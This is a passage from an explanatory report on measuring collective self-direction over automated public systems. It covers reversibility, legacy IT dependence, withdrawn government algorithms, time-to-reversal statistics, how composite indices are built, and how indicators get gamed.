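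Suppose a country has 100 large automated systems, of which five are seriously faulty. A warning sign taken from past scandals appears in four of the faulty systems and in 19 of the other 95. The sign is present in 80% of the faulty systems, but only 4 of the 23 systems with the sign, or 17%, are faulty. To find out whether a sign is useful, researchers would have to look for it in ordinary systems too, and no inquiry has a reason to do that.

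Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) showed that people who know how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely, and do not notice that the knowledge has influenced them. Lawyers in a large department write many cautious memos, and most of the risks they mention never materialise. An inquiry gives prominence to the one memo that proved right. Officials have less of an excuse after a tribunal has ruled against them, because a ruling is harder to mistake for routine caution.

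The quality of the evidence depends on the investigators' powers and on what the parties choose to tell them. Holmes, who held public hearings and could compel evidence, reached a much harsher conclusion about Robodebt in 2023 than the Australian Ombudsman had in 2017. Twala had to rely on what the two sides submitted. He accepted many accounts of wrongful refusal because the department had not answered them, which is proper in a court but doesn't verify them as checking a sample of cases would. An appeal court can also reverse a judge's findings, so it would be premature for a database of scandals to record the 2025 judgment as final.

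Inquiries are a sign that a society can correct its mistakes. Australia and the Netherlands have detailed public records of their failures because their courts, reporters and parliaments could demand documents from the government. A country where nobody can demand them will have few official scandals, no matter how its software treats people. If researchers counted scandals as evidence of lost control, they would give that country a better score than Australia or the Netherlands.

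## Evidence on how hard policies and systems are to reverse

In November 2019 the Australian government stopped raising Robodebt debts from averaged income alone. It agreed to the latest round of compensation almost six years later. Because a society can stop a system quickly but take much longer to repair the harm, a single score for reversibility would obscure the difference.

### Five kinds of reversibility

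| Kind | What has to be possible | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Somebody accountable can repeal or amend the rule | Who holds the power and what majority they need |
| Technical | Engineers can switch the system off or replace it | A trial shutdown, and a list of other systems that use its output |
| Organisational | People can take over the work | Fallback drills and tests of unaided skill |
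| Financial | The public body can afford to leave | The full cost of leaving, compared with the annual budget |
| Remedial | Officials can find the people harmed and make good their losses | The share of those people repaid by a fixed date |

Australia's aged-care tool would do well on organisational reversibility, because trained assessors still interview every applicant and could recommend a level of funding. Parliament could also lift the ban on overriding the tool. But people who got too little help in the last year of their lives cannot be given it later. Belmor, the imaginary state that depends on its software supplier, fails the technical and organisational tests, but if the software had underpaid people, a bank transfer would make up for much of the loss.

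Averaging the five would be a mistake, because stopping a system without disrupting the service usually takes all of the first four. A country with excellent legal powers but no caseworkers may be unable to do it. Moon and Boudreaux add that, besides expertise and institutional knowledge, an organisation needs what they call deliberative infrastructure, which would include working forums where people can decide to change course.

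### Why old policies are harder to undo

The political scientist Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) explains why a policy can become harder to leave the longer it runs. It illustrates path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Each time, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. After a few hundred draws the share of red balls hardly moves, but it could have settled almost anywhere between none and all. The first few draws matter most, because by the hundredth, one more ball changes the share by less than a percentage point.

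Pierson takes four sources of this kind of feedback from economics: set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. A ministry that adopts benefits software pays for much of it at the start. Its staff get better at using it, other agencies build procedures around its output, and everyone plans as if it will stay. Pierson argues that politics makes reversal even harder, because voters struggle to trace a bad result to a particular policy, and a minister who funds a change this year may be out of office when the improvements arrive.

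Pensions are Pierson's best-known example. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), he describes how Margaret Thatcher's government cut back Britain's earnings-related state pension in 1986, when the scheme was only eight years old and few people had built up much entitlement. Mature schemes, in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners, are much harder to replace with private saving, because workers during the changeover would have to pay for their parents' generation as well as save for themselves.

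However, long survival alone is weak evidence of path dependence. A policy may last because people like it, or because nobody has thought about it for years. Better evidence comes from cases where people who want to end a policy gain the power to try.

### When opponents take office

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, studied such moments in the US federal government. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman had found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, which fitted the common belief that agencies live for ever. But Kaufman had compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed every agency that opened and closed in between. Lewis instead listed 426 agencies created since 1946 and found that 251 had gone by the end of 1997. (The paper gives this as 62%, but it is 59%.)

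Lewis then estimated the hazard rate, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. The rate was about 67% higher when the president's party differed from that of the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. If the same holds for software, a system that a minister set up by order should be easier to remove than one that parliament wrote into law.

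Closing an agency often leaves its policy in place. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions had changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new board. A government can likewise replace a software supplier and rename the system without changing the rule it applies. Researchers should therefore record when the rule ends separately from when the program ends.

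A government that often closes agencies is not necessarily correcting its mistakes. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, but agencies that did badly against their targets were no more likely to be closed. The replacements performed no better. Carpenter and Lewis argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians have reason to hesitate, because abolishing an agency is irreversible and replacing it costs money. This supports having a power to suspend doubtful software during an investigation, as long as people can do its work in the meantime.

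### Laws with an expiry date

A sunset clause ends a law, programme or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is meant to put the burden on those who want to keep the policy. Colorado passed the first American sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had some version by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Results were mixed, and some states later repealed their laws.

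In the United States, federal spending often continues after its authorisation expires. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counts 1,447 authorisations of spending that had expired before the 2026 budget year. Congress still provided $494 billion in connection with 512 of them. In its report for 2024, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 49% of the authorisations it listed had expired at least a decade earlier, the oldest in 1980. House and Senate rules can block spending that has no current authorisation, but Congress has often waived them. These expiry dates are weaker than a true sunset clause because they mostly guide funding decisions, and a programme can continue after they pass.

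True sunset laws have a better record under some conditions. Jones and Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, find the most consistent gains where the laws apply to agencies. Laws that apply to regulations helped only if legislators exercised real oversight and regulations expired unless legislators acted. Otherwise the expiry dates became symbolic. According to *New Research*, from the Cicero Institute, the think tank where Quandt works, the study covered American states from 1963 to 2022 and tested whether sunset laws deliver leaner, more efficient government. That is a different question from whether legislators reconsidered each policy carefully.

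A sunset clause may help a government introduce a permanent policy. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that bills with such clauses are more likely to pass. If legislators then renew these laws out of habit, they end up keeping policies they might have rejected if proposed as permanent. Counting agency closures, however, understates the effect of sunset reviews. The Mercatus Center describes the reviews as a bargaining tool, because an agency that needs renewal has a reason to listen to the legislature.

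An expiry date for an automated benefits system is credible only if there is another way to pay claimants as soon as the system expires. If the caseworkers who could take over have gone, parliament will have to renew the system whatever the review finds. Researchers could distinguish real reviews from routine ones by recording whether each expiring system lapsed, changed, continued after a hearing or continued without debate, and whether a working alternative existed at the time.

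### Old systems and large suppliers

Audits of government technology provide the best evidence on technical and financial reversibility. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) drew on a survey of leaders at 120 public organisations. In the review, a system counts as "legacy" if, for example, its supplier no longer supports it or nobody can update it. On average, legacy systems made up about 28% of the technology in central government organisations, ranging from 10% to 60%. Around 15% of respondents could not estimate the share. Maintaining a legacy system often costs three to four times as much as maintaining a modern alternative.

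Half of the respondents said that money for repairing old systems is frequently spent on something else. Britain's driver licensing agency, for example, postponed modernisation to pay for changes in electric vehicle policy, and the delay made later policies harder to carry out.

In the United States, GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) reports that 24 large agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79% of their technology budgets, on running and maintaining existing systems. That figure includes newer systems, and the share spent on legacy systems is unknown. Progress on the systems that most need modernising is more informative. GAO named ten in 2019, and agencies had finished modernising three by February 2025. The 11 systems on GAO's new list are between 23 and 60 years old. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records. It abandoned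 the first three attempts and paused the fourth in 2023 after complaints from veterans and clinicians.

Replacing an old system can be unattractive even when it would save money. Suppose an agency pays €4 million a year for its software and could run a replacement for €2.5 million, but moving the data, retraining staff and running both systems during the switch would cost €9 million. The change would take six years to pay for itself (9 ÷ 1.5), longer than most ministers stay in office. Real savings can also be slow to appear. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) found that a federal fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025, and that 11 of them had so far saved a total of $13.5 million. Expected savings from 24 projects total $1.06 billion.

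A few suppliers dominate the market. All respondents to the British survey used one of two leading cloud providers, which rent out computing power and storage, and only 28% thought their organisation could properly monitor its suppliers' performance. The National Audit Office's *Public services can benefit from government improving how it works* calls for a strategy to deal with suppliers "who are bigger than government themselves". Government Transformation's *NAO highlights critical gaps in Government digital procurement* reports that a team of 15 manages the government's relations with 19 of its largest digital suppliers. Governments could reduce their dependence on any one provider by using several, but officials at 11 of 24 American agencies said this raised technical problems, such as getting different providers' services to work together, according to GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026).

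The Netherlands Court of Audit found in *Dutch central government entered the cloud ill-prepared* (2025) that ministries had made no risk assessment for 84 of their 126 most important public cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft or Google supplied more than half of the 126.

The same court's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of an agency that could not leave its contracts on time. Logius, which runs digital services for the Dutch government, spent €80.5 million irregularly in 2025 on contracts that had expired years earlier. Extending them broke procurement rules, but Logius needed them to keep services running, including DigiD, the login for government websites. The value of contracts that an agency extends past their final date would be an easily obtained indicator of dependence, although poor planning can produce the same figure.

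A researcher could find the problem earlier by checking contracts for the notice period, the format in which the supplier must return the data, any duty to help with the move, and a right to keep using the software until the move is complete. Some governments have not settled these questions. The Auditor General of Manitoba found that the Canadian province had no clearly defined strategy for ending its use of a cloud provider.

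### Algorithms that governments withdrew

Public bodies do abandon automated systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 cases in which governments in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had paused, cancelled or banned one. Only about half (31) involved systems in regular use. Governments stopped another 9 systems after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition.

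| Factor in the decision | Number of systems (a system can have several) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

The most common reason is encouraging because it means officials sometimes abandoned a system after noticing that it did not work. Outside pressure seems to matter more once a system is in use. Of the 31 systems that governments withdrew at that stage, 17 had faced critical or investigative media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. These categories overlap, and Redden and colleagues found many of their cases through news reports, so systems that an agency dropped quietly are probably under-represented. Nobody knows how many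 systems were in use, so a withdrawal rate cannot be calculated from the 61 cases.

The Next Web's *Will the UK's housebuilding algorithm join the government's growing AI graveyard* (2020) describes three British withdrawals of automated systems that came to light in August 2020. The government scrapped a visa algorithm after allegations that it favoured white applicants. England dropped a model for calculating school exam results after evidence emerged that it had penalised poorer pupils. About 20 councils had stopped using a tool for detecting benefit fraud.

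The government dropped the exam model four days after sixth-formers received their results. It could act quickly partly because schools had already submitted teachers' own assessments, which it could use instead. The reversal did not fully fix the problem, since universities had begun giving away places based on the original grades. The four-day figure also understates how long the government took to respond to concerns, because a parliamentary committee had warned in July that the system could be unfair to some pupils.

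### Time to reversal

Time to reversal is the interval from the first credible warning to the effective halt. A credible warning identifies the fault and comes from somebody in a position to know, such as a lawyer, an auditor or a group with documented cases. The effective halt is the date the practice stops for everyone. The South African judgment of January 2025 does not count as an effective halt, because the government's appeal has kept the old checks in place.

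These are the intervals for the four systems that inquiries and courts examined, counted in months up to December 2026:

| Case | From the first documented warning | From the first adverse ruling or finding |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 59 | 32 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 31 | 26 |
| Aged-care tool | 14 so far | 2 so far |
| Distress grant | 62 so far | 23 so far |

The two finished cases took an average of 45 months from the first warning. This average is misleadingly short because slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished, and South Africa's open case has already lasted longer than either finished one. Counting the two open cases as if they ended today lowers the average further, to 41.5 months, because it treats their minimum durations as final.

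Statisticians call an unfinished case right-censored. Lewis's data also included such cases, the agencies that still existed when the data ended. One way to handle them is the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each case for as long as it has been observed. When the Dutch rule fell at 31 months, it was one of three cases that had lasted that long, so the estimated share still unreversed drops from 1 to 2/3. The aged-care tool is not among the three because it has been observed for less than 31 months. When Robodebt ended at 59 months, it was one of two remaining cases, so the share falls to 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3. The median, the time by which at least half of cases have ended, is therefore 59 months.

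By this estimate, two thirds of faults were still in place three years after the first warning, and one third after five. Four cases are far too few for a general conclusion, and the method assumes that recent faults will take about as long to correct as older ones. But an advantage of publishing these shares instead of an average correction time is that they can be estimated even if some faults are never corrected.

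The choice of cases introduces a larger bias. Inquiries seldom examine faults that an agency fixed within a week, and a fault that nobody has noticed has no starting date. An agency could reduce the first problem by logging every credible warning when it arrives, before anyone knows whether it is right. The log would also prevent investigators from choosing the starting date with hindsight.

### Commitments that people chose

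Some policies are valuable because they are hard to undo. A 30-year-old has little reason to rely on a pension that any new government could cancel, and a constitutional right would offer a minority little protection if an ordinary majority could remove it. A treaty is worth signing only if the other side will probably keep to it. An index that gave countries higher scores for policies that are easy to reverse would therefore give them lower scores for keeping commitments like these.

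An assessment should distinguish chosen irreversibility from the accidental kind, which Hohnerlein traces to side effects of political decisions. People who choose a commitment can agree in advance how it may end. The European Union's treaty gives a departing member two years to negotiate before its membership lapses, unless everyone agrees to an extension. The Paris climate agreement lets a country withdraw with a year's notice after its first three years. Both deliberately make leaving slow, and members knew the terms when they joined.

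Accidental irreversibility seldom comes with such terms. Congress, for example, never voted to keep a computer program for 60 years. A pension scheme can involve both kinds, because the state promised people an income but did not promise to calculate it with particular software. The promise is safer if the state can replace the software, so arguments for keeping the promise do not justify depending on that software.

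Some cases fall in between, such as a 15-year software contract with a large exit fee that a minister signs a month before an election. The minister chose the commitment and may have got a lower price for it, but voters had no chance to debate it and the next government has to pay to leave. A researcher should record who made a commitment, whether parliament knew the terms, and whom it protects. Difficulty in reversing a decision would then count against a society's capacity to direct itself if nobody chose that difficulty, while a constitutional right or a treaty's notice period would not.

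## Combining the indicators into one instrument

A minister or a newspaper may want one answer to whether an agency, or a whole country, can still direct itself. Appeal records, fallback drills, surveys and reversal times each supply part of that answer. The usual way to combine them is a composite index, a single score computed from several indicators. The best-known example is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, years of schooling and national income per person (UNDP, *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes*, 2025).

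### From indicators to a score

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides building an index into ten steps. The builder defines the concept and its parts before looking for data, so that what the index measures doesn't depend on which data happen to be available. Data can describe inputs, such as the number of staff who handle appeals, or outputs, such as the number of wrong decisions they correct. To measure performance, the handbook recommends using outputs, or outputs per unit of input, because an agency can raise its score on an index that includes inputs by spending money to no effect.

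Some agencies will not have the figures. Leaving those agencies out, or filling each gap with an average, can mislead if the gaps are related to the missing values. An agency with a high error rate has a reason not to measure it, so giving it the average rate of its peers would understate its errors. The OECD warns that no statistical test can detect this kind of gap.

The indicators come in different units, such as months and percentages, so the builder has to put them on a common scale, a step called normalisation. The min–max method gives the worst performer 0 and the best 1. If agencies take between 2 and 12 months to correct an error, one that takes 5 months scores (12 − 5) ÷ (12 − 2), or 0.7. If an agency that takes 62 months joins the comparison, the five-month agency's score rises to (62 − 5) ÷ (62 − 2), or 0.95, although it has not become any faster. Fixing the end points in advance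 avoids this.

The builder must then decide how much each indicator counts. Any set of weights is a value judgement, including equal weights. If an index has three indicators of contestability and one of reversibility, weighting all four equally makes contestability count three times as much as reversibility. The handbook illustrates how much the choice can matter using an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Norway came 5th when each country received the weights that favoured it most, 12th with equal weights, and 16th when experts set the weights by comparing indicators in pairs.

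Before publishing, the builder should vary the doubtful choices and check whether the results hold. A computer can try thousands of combinations of weights, formulas and ways of filling in missing data, and record the range of ranks each country gets. The last steps are to break the score into its components to see what drives it, compare it with related measures, and present it clearly.

GDP is a composite index too, but economic theory supports using market prices as its weights. *Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) uses the term "mashup index" for an index whose builder is free to choose both the contents and the weights, limited only by the available data. Any index of collective self-direction would currently be a mashup index, because nobody has worked out how much extra retained expertise would make up for a given loss of contestability. Ravallion asks builders to state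 such trade-offs, since most users never look for them.

### One weak component

Suppose an agency scores 0.9 for contestability, 0.9 for retained expertise, 0.9 for public influence and 0.1 for reversibility. Three common formulas give very different results:

| Formula | Calculation | Score | Assumption about substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 4 | 0.70 | A gain in one component fully makes up for an equal loss in any other |
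| Geometric mean | Fourth root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.52 | Strong components make up for a weak one only partly |
| Minimum | The lowest of the four | 0.10 | Nothing makes up for the weakest component |

The arithmetic mean gives this agency the same score as one with 0.7 on every component. With the geometric mean, equal proportional changes in opposite directions cancel out, so doubling reversibility to 0.2 would make up for halving retained expertise to 0.45. The geometric mean also gives managers a reason to work on the weakest component. Raising reversibility from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the score from 0.52 to 0.62, while raising contestability from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts it only to 0.53. Either change would add 0.025 to the arithmetic mean.

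The HDI switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean in 2010 so that its three dimensions would no longer be perfect substitutes. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, calls this arguably the most significant measurement innovation in that year's report. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a blog post by a critic, welcomed the end of perfect substitution but showed that the new formula alone considerably lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. A defender of the change argued in NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that people should judge a formula by its principles, regardless of which countries it makes look worse. This is right, but it requires the builder of an index to have principles that can justify the formula.

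For self-direction, the best formula depends on the question. The minimum suits the question of whether an agency could stop its software tomorrow without harming claimants, because the agency needs the legal power, the money and the staff all at once. The minimum is a poor measure of progress, since an agency could improve three components without raising its score. It also exaggerates measurement errors. If the true value of all four components is 0.5, and each measurement is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, the minimum will be 0.4 in 15 cases out of 16. With the geometric mean, a zero in any component makes the whole score zero. If the components were also min–max scaled, any agency that came last on one of them would score zero overall.

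The choice of formula can also reverse a comparison. A second agency that scores 0.6 on every indicator does worse than the first by the arithmetic mean (0.60 against 0.70) but better by the other two formulas. The arithmetic result also depends on the weights. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, propose testing comparisons across the whole range of weights that people can agree on. Suppose they agree only that reversibility should have between 10% and 40% of the weight. The first agency's score then falls from 0.82 to 0.58 as that weight rises, while the second's stays at 0.60, so the agreed range doesn't settle which agency is ahead.

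A builder can avoid trade-offs between indicators by treating each indicator as a voter and each country as a candidate. One country then ranks above another if it scores better on more indicators. But the results can form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, as the three officials' preferences on part-time work did. The OECD concludes from Arrow's theorem that no perfect rule for combining indicators exists.

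### Two indices of power over AI

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index of how much power academia, civil society, the technology sector and government have over one another. It uses the definition of power in *Modern Political Analysis* (Dahl and Stinebrickner, 2003), in which A has power over B if A's wants or intentions affect what B does, or is inclined to do, in the direction A wants. For example, a government can change what a technology company does by passing laws. The index would describe each relationship by six things: A's resources, A's means of using them, the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect, how far A changes the likelihood of each response, and the costs to A and to B.

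Four groups have 12 one-way relationships, and assessing each on six dimensions gives 72 entries. Separating large technology companies from start-ups would add more. Kim and colleagues give examples for some entries but no measurements. They leave the choice of groups, indicators and data to a Delphi process. Experts from all four groups answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the answers, and revise their own over several rounds until the answers settle. Anonymity is especially useful here because a charity's representative might otherwise defer to a well-known professor or a large company.

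Such an index could help with a state like Belmor, since it would record a supplier's power over the government, which existing democracy indices largely miss. But it would not measure self-direction, because Kim and colleagues restrict it to "power over" others and leave out "power with", which people have when they decide things together through discussion and negotiation. "Power with" is much closer to collective self-direction. The technology sector could lose power over government while citizens still could not agree on an aim or change a rule.

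The AI Pluralism Index, which already has pilot scores, rates AI producers on how far the people affected by their systems can influence the systems' objectives, data, safeguards and use (Mushkani, 2026, *Measuring What Matters*). Participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability each make up a quarter of the score, and only practices that leave public evidence count. The longer version, *Measuring What Matters* (2025), gives 1 for verified strong practice, 0.5 for partial evidence and 0 for none. A public consultation earns credit only if the record links people's proposals to a decision and shows either a change or a reasoned refusal. For an appeals channel, the producer has to state who can use it, what evidence they need and how long an answer will take.

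Much of the evidence is missing, so Mushkani calculates three scores. Suppose a producer has ten transparency indicators. Four can be scored from public evidence, at 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the other six are unknown.

- The lower score counts unknowns as 0, which gives 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2.
- The known-only score leaves unknowns out, which gives 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.
- The upper score counts unknowns as 1, which gives 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8.

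Coverage, the share of indicators with evidence, is 40%. These results also depend on whether a coder treats an absence of evidence as a zero or an unknown. Changing one unknown to a zero would lower the known-only score to 0.4 and raise coverage to 50%.

In the pilot, which used evidence collected up to September 2025, OpenAI had the highest known-only score, 0.32, with about 40% coverage. Anthropic followed with 0.20 and about 28% coverage. Google DeepMind, Mistral AI and Stability AI scored between 0.15 and 0.17, and several others, including Meta and Alibaba Cloud, scored about 0.14. Median coverage was about 18%, so more than four fifths of the indicators were unknown for a typical producer.

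This is too little evidence to support a ranking. If coverage was the same in all four parts of the index, OpenAI's lower and upper scores would be about 0.13 and 0.73. A producer with a known-only score of 0.14 and coverage of 18% would have lower and upper scores of about 0.03 and 0.85, so either could be more open to outside influence. Mushkani recommends that buyers use the lower score and treat the index as "a practical checklist rather than a headline ranking".

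The index assesses producers, not societies, so even full coverage would not make it a measure of self-direction. A company could consult people on every continent and then sell its model to a ministry that gives claimants no appeal. The index also covers only general-purpose models and generative AI services, so it would exclude a program like Spain's BOSCO. But the requirement that a consultation lead to a recorded decision would work just as well for public agencies.

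### An illustrative profile

A profile reports the components side by side without adding them up. The two tables below are an illustration of what one might contain. Nobody has tested these indicators as a set, and other choices would be reasonable. The first table is for one benefits agency:

| Component | Indicator | Data source | How often | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contestability | Share of wrongful refusals corrected within six months | Random re-audit of refusals, matched with appeal records | Yearly | Auditors may miss facts that the file leaves out |
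| Reversibility | Weeks until a fallback service can keep up with new claims | Fallback drill | Every two years | A short drill may not reveal long-term dependence |
| Retained expertise | Share of closed claims that staff decide correctly without software | Test of randomly chosen staff | Yearly | Staff may take more care in a test than at work |
| Agenda control | Share of options discarded by the software that officials would have wanted to consider | Software log, with a sample reviewed by officials | Every three months | Options that designers never programmed leave no trace |
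| Public influence | Share of public proposals on the system's rules that led to a change | Consultation records | After each consultation | The agency may credit the public with changes it had already planned |

The second table is for a country:

| Component | Indicator | Data source | How often | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contestability | Share of wrongful decisions corrected within six months, across the 20 largest automated systems | Samples drawn by the national audit office | Yearly | Systems that no register lists are left out |
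| Reversibility | Share of faults still in place three years after a credible warning | Public log of warnings kept by an ombudsman | Yearly | There may be few cases, and officials may dispute which warnings were credible |
| Retained expertise | Share of those systems in which public employees can change a rule without the supplier | Trial changes watched by auditors | Every two years | A small trial may be easier than a real reform |
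| Agenda control | Share of attempts to change an automated rule that reached a vote, and where the others stopped | Bills, petitions and ministry files | Each parliamentary term | Some people give up before they propose anything |
| Public influence | Effect of average citizens' views on policy, with those of the affluent and of interest groups held constant | Opinion polls matched with policy records | Every five years | Pollsters seldom ask about rules inside software |

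Each entry should include the raw figure, its margin of error, the previous result and the share of data that is missing. Where coverage is poor, lower and upper scores like Mushkani's would help. If auditors could examine only 12 of the 20 systems and found that public employees could change the rules in 9 of them, the government could report a range from 45% (9 of 20) to 85% (17 of 20). Reporting only 75% (9 of 12) would hide the uncertainty about the eight systems that auditors couldn't examine.

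Averaging agencies' figures does not give the figures for the country. If nine agencies each correct 60% of their wrongful decisions and a tenth corrects 5%, the average is 54.5%. But if the tenth agency makes 90,000 of the country's 100,000 wrongful decisions, the country corrects only 10.5% overall. Agenda control and public influence also depend on parliament, parties and the press, which no agency's records cover. A country profile could add a row on who makes the final decision, since Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the human membership of decisive coalitions in different fields over time. State capacity and democracy scores could appear beside the profile as context.

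### Gaming and independence

An indicator usually becomes less reliable once somebody's budget or reputation depends on it. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year and corrects 90 of these refusals, or 9%. Its managers could wrongly refuse another 1,000 people and correct those refusals the next day. The agency would then have corrected 1,090 of 2,000, or about 55%, while the same 910 people still went without their money. To prevent this, the agency should also have to publish how many wrongful refusals it leaves uncorrected.

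Real targets have had similar effects. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how, when the British government required English hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours, some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. Producers could game the AI Pluralism Index by publishing documents about practices they do not follow. Mushkani tries to limit this by giving credit for outside audits and requiring dated evidence. In the agency profile, the fallback drill would be the easiest indicator to game, because managers who knew the date could call back retired caseworkers. An unannounced drill would be much more informative, though it would also be more disruptive.

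Replacing some indicators every few years makes them harder to game but makes trends harder to follow. One solution is to keep a few fixed and rotate the rest. The publisher should state which changes in the results come from new methods and which from new evidence, as Mushkani's index does.

The people who compile an index can also come under pressure to alter it. When Ravallion wrote, the World Bank's Doing Business index ranked 183 countries on how easy it was to run a business there, and attracted thousands of news reports. This prominence made the index more useful to governments but also more worth manipulating. The bank ended it in 2021, after an outside law firm concluded that staff had altered data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the bank's leadership. The changes kept China in 78th place instead of 85th.

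Kim and colleagues would have experts from all four of their groups measure AI power. This brings in knowledge but also lets the most powerful group help assess itself. Mushkani's rules require members of the governing council to withdraw from decisions about their own organisations, and let anyone challenge a score in public. A national profile needs stronger protection because it would assess the government that pays for it. An audit office that reports to parliament would be a natural choice, if the law gave it access to agencies' files and no minister could delay publication. Agencies would still have to supply much of the data, so the auditors should draw the samples themselves.

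### Profile or single score

A drawback of publishing five figures instead of one is that most people will not read all five. The World Bank's *Can an index ever be a good measure of social inclusion?*, a blog post by a critic of such indices, concedes that the HDI did a lot to push countries to do more on health and education. Kim and colleagues point to the index of market concentration that American officials use to assess mergers. Anthroecology's *A new way to measure progress* argues that the HDI makes a difference because it represents people's aspirations for better lives, and expresses hope that a planned index of countries' relationships with nature will connect with people in the same way.

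A better argument for single scores is that people who read a profile will combine the figures anyway, using weights they don't state, whereas others can at least criticize published weights. For example, a minister who glances at five numbers and decides that the agency is doing well has already weighted them.

Averaging can also make a measure more accurate. If four indicators all measure the same thing, each with a typical independent error of 10 points, their average has a typical error of 5. This is a good reason to combine several ratings of, for example, a bureaucracy's competence. It does not apply to contestability and reversibility, because they are different things. When one is high and the other low, an average hides the difference, which is usually what a reader most needs to know.

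Rankings would also fail to show a decline if automation reduced self-direction by the same amount in every country. When many scores are close together, small differences can move a country several places. In *Pointing the way*, El Kotob, who works on one of the United Nations' composite indices, recommends treating such indices as signals of where to look and warns against taking them as definitive rankings.

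A profile is therefore the better choice for self-direction, and it can still be summarized in one line. The audit office could set a minimum score for each component in advance and report how many components meet it, much as Mushkani recommends minimum scores for buyers. A newspaper could print "four out of five, with reversibility below the minimum", which identifies the problem. The full figures should appear directly underneath, because someone has to choose the minimums and an agency just above one would have little reason to improve.
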